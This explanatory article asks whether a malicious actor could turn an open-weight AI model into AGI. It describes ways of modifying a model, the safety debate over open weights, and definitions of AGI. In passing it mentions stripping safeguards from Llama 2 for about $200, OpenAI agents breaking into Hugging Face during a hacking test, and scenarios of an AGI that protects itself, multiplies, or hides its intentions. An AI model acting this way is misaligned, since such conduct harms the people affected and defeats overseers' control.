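# Could a bad actor turn an open AI model into artificial general intelligence?

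## What can someone change in a model they have downloaded?

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run on their own machines. The download consists mainly of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which determine how it turns input into output. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and people use it only through the developer's service. Claude and the GPT models behind ChatGPT are closed, while Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM, all from Chinese companies, are open-weight.

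Some people who worry about AI risk argue that publishing a model's weights is dangerous because a malicious person could modify a good open model into artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI has several competing definitions. In everyday use, it means roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, and the argument changes considerably under stricter or looser definitions. Under all of them, it depends on what someone with a copy of the weights can do to the model, which in turn depends on how developers make a model and which parts of the process they share.

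### From random numbers to a chatbot

A language model is a very long calculation. Software cuts the input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model combines those numbers with its weights, layer after layer, and produces a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Before training, both the weights and the output are random.

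Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the model works through trillions of tokens of text. At each token, the training software compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the right token. It is about 0.7 if the model gave that token even odds, and about 4.6 if it gave it one chance in a hundred. The software then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty. This procedure doesn't target any particular skill, but good prediction takes grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning, so the model ends up with a broad mixture of all of them. Pretraining also takes a lot of hardware. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the French company Mistral trained its Large 4 model from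 scratch over roughly two months on 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

A model fresh from pretraining mostly just continues text. Given a question, it may produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training, which is all the training after that, turns it into something people can use. Developers usually begin by fine-tuning the model, which means collecting examples of good answers and training on them with the same procedure as before. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and a checker scores the attempts. Suppose it makes eight attempts at a programming problem and two pass the tests. In a simple version of the method, a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, so the average is 0.25. Training then adjusts the weights to make the two passes more likely (0.75 above average) and, more gently, to make the six failures less likely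 (0.25 below). If all eight fail, every attempt equals the average and the weights don't change. During post-training, developers also teach the model to refuse harmful requests.

### What the download contains

A typical open-weight release includes the weights, a description of the architecture (how many layers it has and how they connect), enough code to run the model, a licence, and often a technical report. It usually lacks the training data, the training code and the earlier checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that the developer saved during training.

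For that reason, many people object when companies call such models "open source". *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves the term for releases that also include the training data and code, so that others can replicate the model as well as run it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases against the definition from the Open Source Initiative, a standards body, and found that none included the required description of the training data. Nvidia publishes most of the data behind its Nemotron models, though, and research projects such as OLMo, from the institute Ai2, publish everything.

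Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) argue in *Open-Access AI* that the missing files matter a great deal to anyone modifying a model. Training compresses the data and discards much of it, they argue, so nobody can work out from the weights what went into the model. They conclude that an outsider can tinker with an open model but cannot rebuild it or change its architecture. Using Meta's Llama series as their test case, they argue that a brilliant engineer outside Meta could not have used Llama 2 to build the next best thing.

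Someone with enough computers can resume pretraining a downloaded model on text of their own choosing, without the original data. They can also change its architecture. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how the Beijing company Moonshot AI turned its Kimi K3 model into K3.1 Pro. Moonshot trained K3 much further and replaced some of its attention layers (the parts that relate each token to the others) with a kind that needs less computation. Moonshot had its own data and training code, so this isn't evidence that an outsider would do equally well. An outsider would have to assemble data, write or borrow training software, and guess at what the developer already tried and abandoned, which makes the work harder but not impossible.

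### What a modifier can do with the weights

The simplest change is **fine-tuning on examples**. Nobel and colleagues imagine an engineer who trains a general model on Stephen Sondheim's lyrics until it writes in that style. Fine-tuning easily shifts a model's style, habits and specialised knowledge. It doesn't change the architecture and preserves most of what the model learned in pretraining, although overly aggressive training can damage abilities that the examples don't exercise. A common shortcut freezes the original weights and trains a small correction alongside them. For a grid of 10,000 by 10,000 weights, the correction can be the product of two thin grids, 10,000 by 16 and 16 by 10,000, so the engineer trains 320,000 numbers instead of 100 million.

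**Reinforcement learning** also changes the weights, but the modifier supplies tasks and a way to score the model's attempts instead of example answers. It mostly affects how the model approaches a task, such as whether it plans, checks its work and recovers from errors. It does not change the architecture, and as the case of the eight failures shows, it cannot teach the model from a task the model never solves. Several open models released in 2026 are older models that were given more reinforcement learning.

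- Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3, with much more computation spent on post-training and reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains.
- GLM-5.3, from the company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), keeps the pretrained model of its predecessor. 吕 (2026), in *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全*, for the business outlet Yicai, attributes its gains to longer post-training, more varied task environments and more reinforcement learning.
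- Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro likewise reuses the pretrained model of the previous version. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, add that Xiaomi published a detailed report and some of the training environments, which they call rare at this scale.

In all of these cases, the original developer made the changes. The supply of tasks is probably the hardest part to copy. *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026), from the site ChinaTechNews, describes how Z.ai had AI agents build simulated developer workstations and the programming problems to go in them. Xiaomi's release includes some tasks that outsiders can use. People disagree about how much an outsider could gain from them, and about whether such training creates abilities or only brings out ones already present.

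**Distillation** trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). This copies some of the teacher's skill into the student's weights. The student keeps its own size and architecture, which limits how much it can learn. A modifier who also has the teacher's weights can train the student on the teacher's full list of probabilities at each token, which carries more information than the text alone. Distillation is common in the industry. For example, Brand and Lambert note that Nvidia's Nemotron models have long relied heavily on DeepSeek's models for training.

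**Merging** combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging them number by number. It works best when the models descend from the same earlier model, because weights at the same position in each file then play similar roles. Merging can combine a model specialized in mathematics with one specialized in coding without any training, but it adds nothing that was not in one of the original models.

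The other two changes leave the weights as they were. A **scaffold** is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act, so it can search the web, run code, read the error message and try again. This changes what the model can reach and how long it can work on a task. It also affects test scores. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks, GLM-5.3 scores 61% in a chart from Mistral and 66.9% in Z.ai's own results on the same version of the test. The model is the same, so the difference probably comes from the set-up around it. Franzen makes a similar point about DeepSeek's V4 Pro, whose 57% came from a run inside Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold.

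Finally, someone can **use more computation per answer**, either by letting the model write out a longer chain of reasoning before it replies or by sampling many answers and keeping the best. Mistral builds the first option into Large 4, which has low, medium and high reasoning modes. More computation gives the model more chances to find and correct a mistake, but it does not change the weights, so the model learns nothing that carries over to the next conversation.

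Someone who has downloaded a model can also remove the safeguards its developer trained into it, and the developer cannot recall the model once people have copies. With a closed model, the developer can suspend a user's account or withdraw the model.

### The leading open-weight models in late 2026

People measure a model's size in parameters, which for most purposes means the number of weights. The largest models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. The total number of parameters determines how much memory the model needs, and the number active determines how much arithmetic each token takes. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active. DeepSeek (2026) varies the number active in V4.1-Flash, which uses 8 billion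 of its 552 billion parameters to process input and 16 billion to generate output.

| Model | Developer | Released (2026) | Total parameters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July | 2.8 trillion | 吕 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | weights in November | 2.8 trillion | TechNode |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | August | 753 billion | 吕 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek | September, updated in October | 552 billion | DeepSeek |
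| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | weights in October | 1 trillion | Franzen |

V4.1-Flash is the smallest model in its family, and in September DeepSeek had not yet released the larger V4.1-Pro. In October, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro led the open models in the ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Brand and Lambert, writing that month, considered Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from the company Reflection, the strongest American model under a permissive licence.

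Few people can run the big models at home, even though anyone can download the files. At two bytes per weight, K3.1 Pro takes up 5.6 terabytes. Rounding each weight to half a byte reduces that to 1.4 terabytes, which 问舟 points out is still far more than a single consumer graphics card can hold. Training a model normally takes several times more memory than running it, because the software has to keep track of how to adjust each weight. Someone with one good computer therefore has to modify a much smaller model than the ones in the table, or rent more computing power.

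### Four kinds of bad actor

"A bad actor" could be almost anyone, and the argument about AGI changes a good deal with who is meant.

A **lone individual**, with savings, spare time and perhaps a rented server, can build scaffolds, merge models and do small fine-tuning runs. Reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter model would require someone else to pay for the chips.

A **criminal or terrorist group** has more money and people, and it can steal computing time as well as buy it. It has difficulty staying secret, though, because ordering many chips and recruiting people who know how to train models both attract attention.

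A **company** can hire those people openly and rent thousands of chips without raising suspicion. It may intend no harm but be reckless about what it builds. It is also the actor against which a licence can be enforced, because it has assets and an address. According to Lambert, Kimi K3's licence requires a separate agreement from firms that sell access to the model once they pass a $20 million threshold, and GLM-5.3's requires a security review above $10 billion, while DeepSeek's models use the permissive MIT licence. A terrorist would ignore such terms, and courts have tested few of them.

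A **state** can build its own data centres, direct its own scientists and ignore a foreign licence. Researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army have already adapted an early Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence. Open releases make more difference to a state that has money and engineers but no leading AI laboratory, since a state with such laboratories could train a comparable model itself.

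## Who argues that a modified open model could become AGI, and how does the argument run?

No prominent writer on AI safety seems to argue outright that a malicious person will probably download an open model and modify it into AGI. But there are four related arguments, which people tend to confuse. They differ in how capable the released model already is and what the modifier has to add.

### Leaked algorithms

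The oldest version of the argument predates large language models. When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it said it would share its work, and its co-chair Sam Altman said this would hold even for software that surpassed human intelligence. The blogger Scott Alexander (2015) replied in *Should AI Be Open?* with a story about two researchers. Dr. Good works out the basic principles of AI and puts his work so far on the internet, but he holds off on building a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, until he has finished testing it for safety. Dr. Amoral downloads the work, runs it on a supercomputer and builds a superintelligence first, which can end badly even if he is careless rather than evil.

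The story relies on a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from fairly stupid to superhuman within weeks. Alexander thought this plausible because evolution took about twenty million years to produce hominids with spears, but going from spears to nuclear weapons took only tens of thousands. He suggested that the hard part may be discovering a few basic principles, after which progress only requires simulating more neurons. If so, someone with the code and a big computer could build a superhuman AI.

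People at the top of the field took this seriously. In January 2016 Demis Hassabis of DeepMind sent the essay to Elon Musk, OpenAI's other co-chair, and warned him that open-sourcing AI was "actually very dangerous". The exchange surfaced in the lawsuit Musk v. Altman, and Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces it. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, told his colleagues that if there is a hard takeoff and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything helps an unscrupulous person with an overwhelming amount of hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed.

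In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), the philosopher Nick Bostrom worked out when openness would help a small group. By openness he mostly meant publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. In his simplest model, building AI takes *k* key ideas, and each researcher comes up with any given idea at a rate *r* per year. Someone working alone for *y* years has a chance *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*) of finding a particular idea, and *p*^*k* of finding them all. For a team of *n* people sharing their results, the chance per idea rises to *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*), and the chance of finding them all is *q*^*k*.

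With *ry* = 0.1 and a team of ten, if AI needs five ideas and nobody publishes, the team has about a 10% chance and the loner about 1 in 128,000. If everyone publishes and only one idea is missing, the team has a 63% chance and the loner nearly 10%. Openness therefore gives the loner a real chance, as long as hardware isn't the obstacle. Bostrom argues that openness helps a small group if only one last algorithm is missing and the computing power to exploit it is already available. If hardware is scarce, openness favours those who can afford it, usually governments and large companies.

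Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, expected the first human-level AI to need computing resources that only a few institutions had. He thought it would already use them fairly efficiently, leaving little room for explosive improvement. He also thought secret projects would be hard to hide, so governments could find and stop them. He has been right about the hardware so far. Mistral's Large 4 needed thousands of chips, which no downloaded software could have replaced.

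Alexander has since dropped this version of the worry. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), he recalls that he and others "didn't know about compute, training, or scaling yet" and assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak. On that assumption, anyone who had the model could have been their own frontier lab, meaning a developer of the most capable models. He writes that people today can use an open model but not improve upon it. Taken literally, that is too strong, since people often fine-tune open models, and the same essay points out that anyone can retrain one to hack. He presumably means that they can't make it more capable than the best existing models. That may well be true, but he makes the claim in a footnote and gives no evidence for it.

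### The missing piece

Some people think current models are nearly good enough to become AGI and mainly lack the right scaffold or one clever algorithm. On this view, publishing weights matters because it lets many more people look for the missing scaffold or algorithm.

Connor Leahy is the best-known person to have made a similar claim. According to the podcast Clearer Thinking, he founded EleutherAI, a large volunteer community working on open language models, then moved to Conjecture, a closed-source company that tries to make AI systems controllable. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI* (2024), he said that existing tools were probably enough for anyone who knew how to build AGI, in the sense of human-level intelligence. He said that a dedicated group of hackers with a couple of consumer graphics cards, a couple of MacBooks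 and Meta's Llama 3 could already do it if they got very lucky. He also likes to joke that AGI will be a GPT model plus a thousand lines of Python (a scaffold).

Leahy has two reasons. He is fairly sure that there are undiscovered algorithms at least ten times, and perhaps a million times, more efficient than deep learning, and he knows of no law that would prevent human-level AGI from running on a laptop. He also thinks that hobbyists make crazier bets than companies, which have more to lose as they grow. If AGI requires a crazy idea, a hobbyist or a graduate student is more likely to find it than a company.

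Leahy comes closest to claiming that someone could turn an open model into AGI, but he was not talking about malicious people in particular, and he thought a big company was much more likely to get there with a gigantic training run. In the two years since then, the strongest models have still come from large companies, which fits his main prediction better. The fact that no law rules out AGI on a laptop isn't much evidence that anyone is about to find a way to build it.

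Wide access makes it more likely that someone will find the missing piece. Suppose each group has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stumbling on it. If the groups search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1% with a hundred groups and about 63% with 10,000. The real benefit is smaller because groups read the same papers and try many of the same things. The group that succeeds probably wouldn't be malicious, but it might well post its discovery online, where a malicious group could copy it.

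Much of this search doesn't need open weights, because anyone can pay for access to a closed model and write a scaffold around it. In April 2023 an anonymous developer used AutoGPT, an early scaffold for OpenAI's models, to set up an agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It achieved nothing, but it showed that at least one person was willing to try. With open weights, people can run such experiments where the model's developer can't see or stop them. They can also retrain the model if the scaffold isn't enough.

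### Late elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it has but doesn't show by default. Techniques for doing this keep improving, and a model published two years ago is still on people's hard drives. A developer could therefore test a model carefully, find nothing alarming, publish it, and learn later that it was capable of more.

Something like this has already happened on a small scale. Meta released the largest Llama 3 model in July 2024. By early 2025, researchers had shown that about a thousand worked examples could turn an ordinary open model into one that reasons at length before it answers, which makes it much better at mathematics. Tests in mid-2024 would have missed this because hardly anyone knew to try it. Some people conclude that developers should judge a release by how much computation went into the model, or by how well it predicts text, because tests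 on release day can only measure the abilities that current techniques bring out.

The worry matters less while developers keep releasing better open models. Someone who wants to build AGI in late 2026 has little reason to start from Llama 3 when they could use Kimi K3.1 Pro. Eliciting new capabilities from old models is mainly a problem if developers plan to keep publishing models until they become dangerous and then stop, because the last model that looked safe would stay in circulation while people kept finding ways to make it more capable.

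### A released AGI

The fourth version of the argument starts with a developer who has already built AGI. It comes from Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (Aguirre, 2025) defines AGI as autonomous systems that perform most tasks as well as a human expert. Aguirre notes that Mark Zuckerberg said in 2024 that Meta would build AGI and open-source it, and that people at DeepSeek have announced similar plans. Theft or an employee's carelessness could have the same effect as a deliberate release.

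Aguirre argues that someone would soon remove any safeguards such a system had, because the kind of training that puts safeguards in can also take them out. Removing Llama 2's safeguards this way cost about $200 in server fees. The system would then be an expert in everything and would work for anyone. He compares it to an invasive species because it could acquire resources, protect itself and multiply, and he expects it would go on to improve itself.

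Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has made a similar argument by analogy. Anyone who would not publish the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus, he argues, should also hesitate to publish the algorithms and parameters of an AGI. The analogy is awkward because the US National Institutes of Health does publish the smallpox genome. But making a virus from its genome takes materials and a laboratory, which governments can police to some extent, whereas running a set of weights takes only computers.

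Aguirre and Bengio both discuss what happens once AGI exists. In their scenario, the developer has already done the hard part, which is building the AGI, and the bad actor changes which tasks it will carry out. Someone could accept everything they say and still think no outsider could turn a less capable model into AGI.

### When would the modification make the difference?

For the claim in its literal form to be true, all of the following have to hold:

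1. Someone malicious or reckless gets hold of the weights and wants to build AGI.
2. The released model isn't AGI already.
3. The changes that this person can afford are enough to make it AGI.
4. They couldn't have got there just as easily without the weights, for instance by stealing a better model or training their own.

ChaosGPT suggests that somebody will always want to try. Whether they can succeed depends on three quantities. Let *S* be the capability of the released model, *G* the gain that the modifier can afford, and *T* the threshold for AGI, under whichever definition is in use. The modification makes the difference only if

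*S* < *T* ≤ *S* + *G*.

In a hypothetical example, the threshold is 100 points, an individual can add 2 points, and a company can add 6.

| Released model | After the individual's changes | After the company's changes |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 92 | 96 |
| 96 | 98 | 102, now AGI |
| 100, already AGI | 102 | 106 |

In the first row, nobody produces an AGI, though a bad actor has a better model. The middle row is the only one where somebody turns a model that wasn't AGI into one that is, and only the company can do it. In the last row, the developer has published an AGI, as Aguirre fears, and the modifier at most makes it stronger or removes its safeguards.

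The four arguments make different assumptions about these quantities. The 2015 worry was that *G* would be enormous for anyone with enough hardware. Leahy suspects that *S* is already close to *T*, so a small but lucky *G* might be enough. The late elicitation argument is that *G* keeps growing after the release. Aguirre and Bengio assume that *S* has already reached *T*.

Open models also keep improving, which limits how much modification matters. Suppose they gain 2 points a month on the same scale. The company can reach AGI once someone publishes a model at 94, three months before an open model would reach 100 without modification. The individual can reach it one month before. More generally, modification brings AGI forward by *G* divided by the monthly rate of progress. Alexander puts the best open models about six months behind the best closed ones, so in this example a closed developer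 would have had AGI for three months before the company did. But if everyone stopped publishing stronger models once open models reached 96, modification would be the only way to get from an open model to AGI, and the company could take as long as it needed.

Treating capability as a single number is a simplification, because a model can be better than almost any programmer and still be poor at learning a new job over several months. If AGI means being able to do any intellectual work that a person can, whether the model qualifies depends on its weakest skill, and making it even better at programming doesn't bring it any closer. Under a definition based on most economically valuable work, large gains in a few important skills could be enough. Gains from different methods also can't simply be added together, because a scaffold and a round of training may fix the same weakness. And *G* can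 depend on *S*, since a more capable model could help its owner improve it.

### Do AI safety researchers believe this?

Alexander wrote *Open Questions On Open Weights* after Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and more than a hundred other companies publicly supported open weights. Some supporters suspected that the opposition came from what he describes as a loose group of AI safety advocates, effective altruists, rationalists and pause activists. He belongs to that group, and he says most safety organisations have stayed "quietly neutral". He knows of none that has made opposition to open weights central to its campaigning. A few back policies that would rule out some open models, but they treat this as collateral damage.

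He describes himself as neutral too. He points out that the closed companies don't know how to align AI either, so hobbyists wouldn't be undermining a solution that someone else already has. If those companies did solve alignment, their six-month lead would give them time to warn everyone and prepare before an equally capable open model appeared. This assumes that a company would tell people if it saw something frightening in its own model, and companies have made only limited promises to do that.

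Safety researchers who discuss the subject online have also complained that outsiders misread them. They say that few of them fear the direct effects of current open models, and that some value those models because much safety research depends on them. They object to a policy of publishing every future model, however capable. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, had already noted disagreement about openness both inside and outside the safety community, and thought that people were right to fear a concentration of power over AGI. More recently, the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* has looked for a middle path between fully open and fully closed models, while warning that openness can undermine safety if nobody can monitor and respond to misuse.

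Few AI safety people have defended the literal claim that a bad actor could turn an open model into AGI, so it is mostly inaccurate to attribute it to them in general. But Leahy did say that AGI from an open model was possible, and the essay *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* raised a concern close to the Dr. Amoral story, that unknown people or organisations would use whatever research OpenAI published.

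### The case against restricting open models

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, wrote one of the fullest replies to the safety side. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responds to a proposal to license the developers of frontier models. Howard grants, for the sake of argument, that AI could become the most powerful technology in history, and argues that restrictions would make that situation worse.

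He argues that restrictions wouldn't keep models away from determined people. Thieves can copy weights, and in 2023 anyone with about $100 million could train a model comparable to the best. Most governments and large companies can afford that. He suggests that volunteers could also pool their gaming computers, though he admits this would be hard to organise. If he is right, having the weights makes less difference to a bad actor than the literal claim requires. But the actors he lists are mostly rich organisations or skilled thieves. He leaves out lone individuals and small groups that would struggle to break into a well-defended company, and they would gain the most from a free download.

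Howard is more persuasive on the concentration of power. Someone with the full model can do far more with it than someone who reaches it through a restricted service. If the technology is as powerful as its critics fear, a handful of companies could end up stronger than any state. In 2015 Alexander answered this sort of concern by saying that a world run by Google would be bad, but not nearly as bad as human extinction. That answer holds if open release makes extinction much more likely, as he thought it did because he took a hard takeoff seriously. He now gives the concern more weight. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* he says that open-weight supporters "have a point", and that without open weights there are fewer ways for people to enter the AGI era as free citizens rather than corporate serfs.

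Howard would also rather regulate what people do with a model than how they develop it. He argues that a model only calculates numbers and can't do any harm until someone uses it. The law treats most general-purpose tools this way, which works when the person responsible survives, can be found and has something to lose. It works less well for AGI as Aguirre defines it, which could act by itself and cause damage that no court could undo. Developing a model has also become harder to distinguish from using it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills.

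His last argument is that most people aren't bad, so if everyone has powerful AI, many more people will use it to protect each other than to attack. Altman had said much the same in 2015. Bostrom replies that having more defenders may not help if attack is much cheaper than defence. He gives the example of an engineered microorganism that costs little to make and a great deal to guard against. If all the defenders' AIs are copies of the same open model, they may also share the same flaw. Nobody knows whether attack will be that much cheaper, and it probably depends on the kind of attack.

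Howard also took comfort in a forecast that put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1%. Few forecasters would put it that low now.

*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, argues that governments should allow powerful open models by default and restrict them only on confident evidence of a serious risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. It considers estimates of catastrophe too speculative to meet that standard, and notes that experts disagree widely about whether people will lose control of advanced AI. It sees the harms of restricting open models as fairly certain. Everyone would have to rent essential technology from a few companies, which the essay calls "digital feudalism", and people would lose the ability to adapt models to their own needs. By August 2025, developers had shared about 160,000 modified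 versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama.

The obvious reply is that confident evidence may come too late. Regulators can recall most products after the first accidents, but the essay's author accepts that nobody may be able to withdraw an open model if a dangerous ability turns up after release. Alexander would let governments react to crimes committed with open models, because he expects small disasters before large ones. He wouldn't wait for evidence of a takeover by a superintelligent AI, because it would try to hide its intentions until it was ready. Some of the essay's evidence is also out of date. Its author wrote in 2025 that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, but a year later Alexander called AI very good at hacking, "maybe superhuman".

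The two sides are closer on what to do before a release. The AI Frontiers essay would accept a rule requiring frontier developers to get an outside evaluation, share the results with government institutes and document their reasons for releasing a model. But testing the model as released measures only *S*. To find out whether someone could modify it into AGI, the evaluators would have to try to do so themselves, with about as much money and skill as the people they are worried about.

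## What does AGI mean, and has it already been built?

To determine whether someone could modify a model into AGI, evaluators would need to know what counts as AGI, and people define it very differently. In September 2026, OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive both suggested that AI had reached AGI, but other experts looked at the same model and said it hadn't. They disagreed partly about what the model could do, but mostly about what "AGI" means.

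Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, notes that a survey two decades ago had already collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. The best-known definitions of AGI differ in what they measure as well as in how much they require. Some measure paid work, some measure human mental abilities, and others measure how quickly a system learns.

### Paid work and profit

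OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". "Highly autonomous" rules out a system that needs someone to correct it every few minutes, even if the result is good. "Outperform" means matching people isn't enough. "Most" allows some failures, and "economically valuable work" leaves out abilities that nobody pays for, such as following the plot of a film.

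The charter doesn't define "humans" or "most." *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) points out that "humans" could mean the best person at each task, a random person or an average one. "Most" could be measured by number of occupations or by share of wages. If an AI outperformed people in 60 of 100 occupations, but those 60 accounted for only 40% of all wages, it would be AGI by the first measure but not the second.

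Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposes a more concrete test, which he calls the economic Turing test. An AI passes the test for a particular job if it does the work without revealing that it is an AI and the employer decides to hire it. Mann prefers the term "transformative AI" and would say it has arrived once AI can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by pay.

*The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) cites a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. The companies needed a definition because some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would end when AGI arrived. The programmer Simon Willison has collected their public statements about this clause. A later version required an independent panel of experts to confirm any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The companies amended the contract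 again in April 2026, and by September an interviewer for the newsletter Stratechery understood that the clause was gone.

Profit is a strange measure of intelligence because it also depends on prices, customers and competitors. By this measure, an extraordinarily capable system would never qualify as AGI if its developer gave it away. Fletcher and Khan point out that an ordinary product might qualify if the company sold it for long enough.

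### Human mental abilities

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". He includes what the most gifted people can do. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with him, also uses a lower bar, "minimal AGI", which is an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. A minimal AGI wouldn't have to discover a new theory of physics, but it couldn't have the gaps found in current models, where a system that can prove a hard theorem gets stuck on something most people find easy.

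Both are single thresholds. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes a grid instead. One side is performance compared with people's, and the other is generality, meaning whether the system handles one narrow area or a wide range of mental tasks.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
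| 2. Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Voice assistants | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue at chess | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold at predicting protein shapes | None |

"Levels of AGI" defines a "Competent AGI" as a system that does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills but not physical work. The paper considers this level the closest to what people usually mean by AGI. It rates systems by what they could do, whether or not anyone has put them to use, and rates autonomy on a separate scale. Its main gap is the lack of an agreed list of tasks, so two people can place the same model at different levels.

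*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI with the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from about a century of data on human ability tests. It scores a system on ten broad abilities drawn from the theory. Each counts for 10% of the total, and a system is AGI when it scores 100%.

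| Ability (each out of 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory (holding things in mind) | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage (retaining new things) | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval (recalling facts without inventing them) | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
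| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The test requires the abilities of one educated person, but not motor skills or specialised professional know-how. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories, like an employee who knows a great deal but forgets each evening what happened that day.

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the abilities equally because they want to reward breadth. Speed, which includes typing speed and reaction time, therefore counts for 10% of the total, the same as reasoning. Models with the same total can also differ in important ways. A model that scores 9 out of 10 in every ability and a model that scores 10 in nine abilities and 0 in the tenth both get 90%, but only the second completely lacks an ability, which could make it useless for certain jobs.

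It's also unclear whether a breakdown of human abilities applies to a machine. Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that people with brain damage can lose language and still do mathematics or play chess, whereas Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google sees no clean separation between language and reasoning in language models.

### Speed of learning

In 2007, well before large language models, Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence without mentioning humans at all. They described it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned that into a formula for "universal intelligence":

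Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every environment *μ* in the set *E*.

- *π* is the agent, meaning the rule that picks each action from everything the agent has seen so far.
- *μ* is an environment, such as a maze or a card game, which answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, with total rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
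- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- *K*(*μ*) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Simple environments have a low *K*.
- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit. Simple environments therefore count for more.
- Υ(*π*) is the total, the agent's universal intelligence.

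With only three environments, where *K* is 2, 3 and 5, the weights are 0.25, 0.125 and about 0.031. A specialist that scores 1 in the simplest environment, 0.2 in the next and 0 in the hardest gets a total of 0.25 + 0.025 + 0 = 0.275. An all-rounder that scores 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8 gets a higher total, 0.175 + 0.1 + 0.025 = 0.3, even though it doesn't get a perfect score in any environment.

The formula is exact, but nobody can use it directly, because it sums over infinitely many environments and no program can work out *K* for all of them. It also gives a degree of intelligence but no threshold for AGI. Someone would have to add one, perhaps the score of a typical person, which nobody knows.

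François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, thinks skill is the wrong thing to measure, because a developer can raise a system's skill just by giving it enough practice data. In a 2019 paper he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it got and how different the new task was from the old ones. If one system learns a new card game in ten rounds and another needs ten million to play equally well, the first is far more intelligent by this definition.

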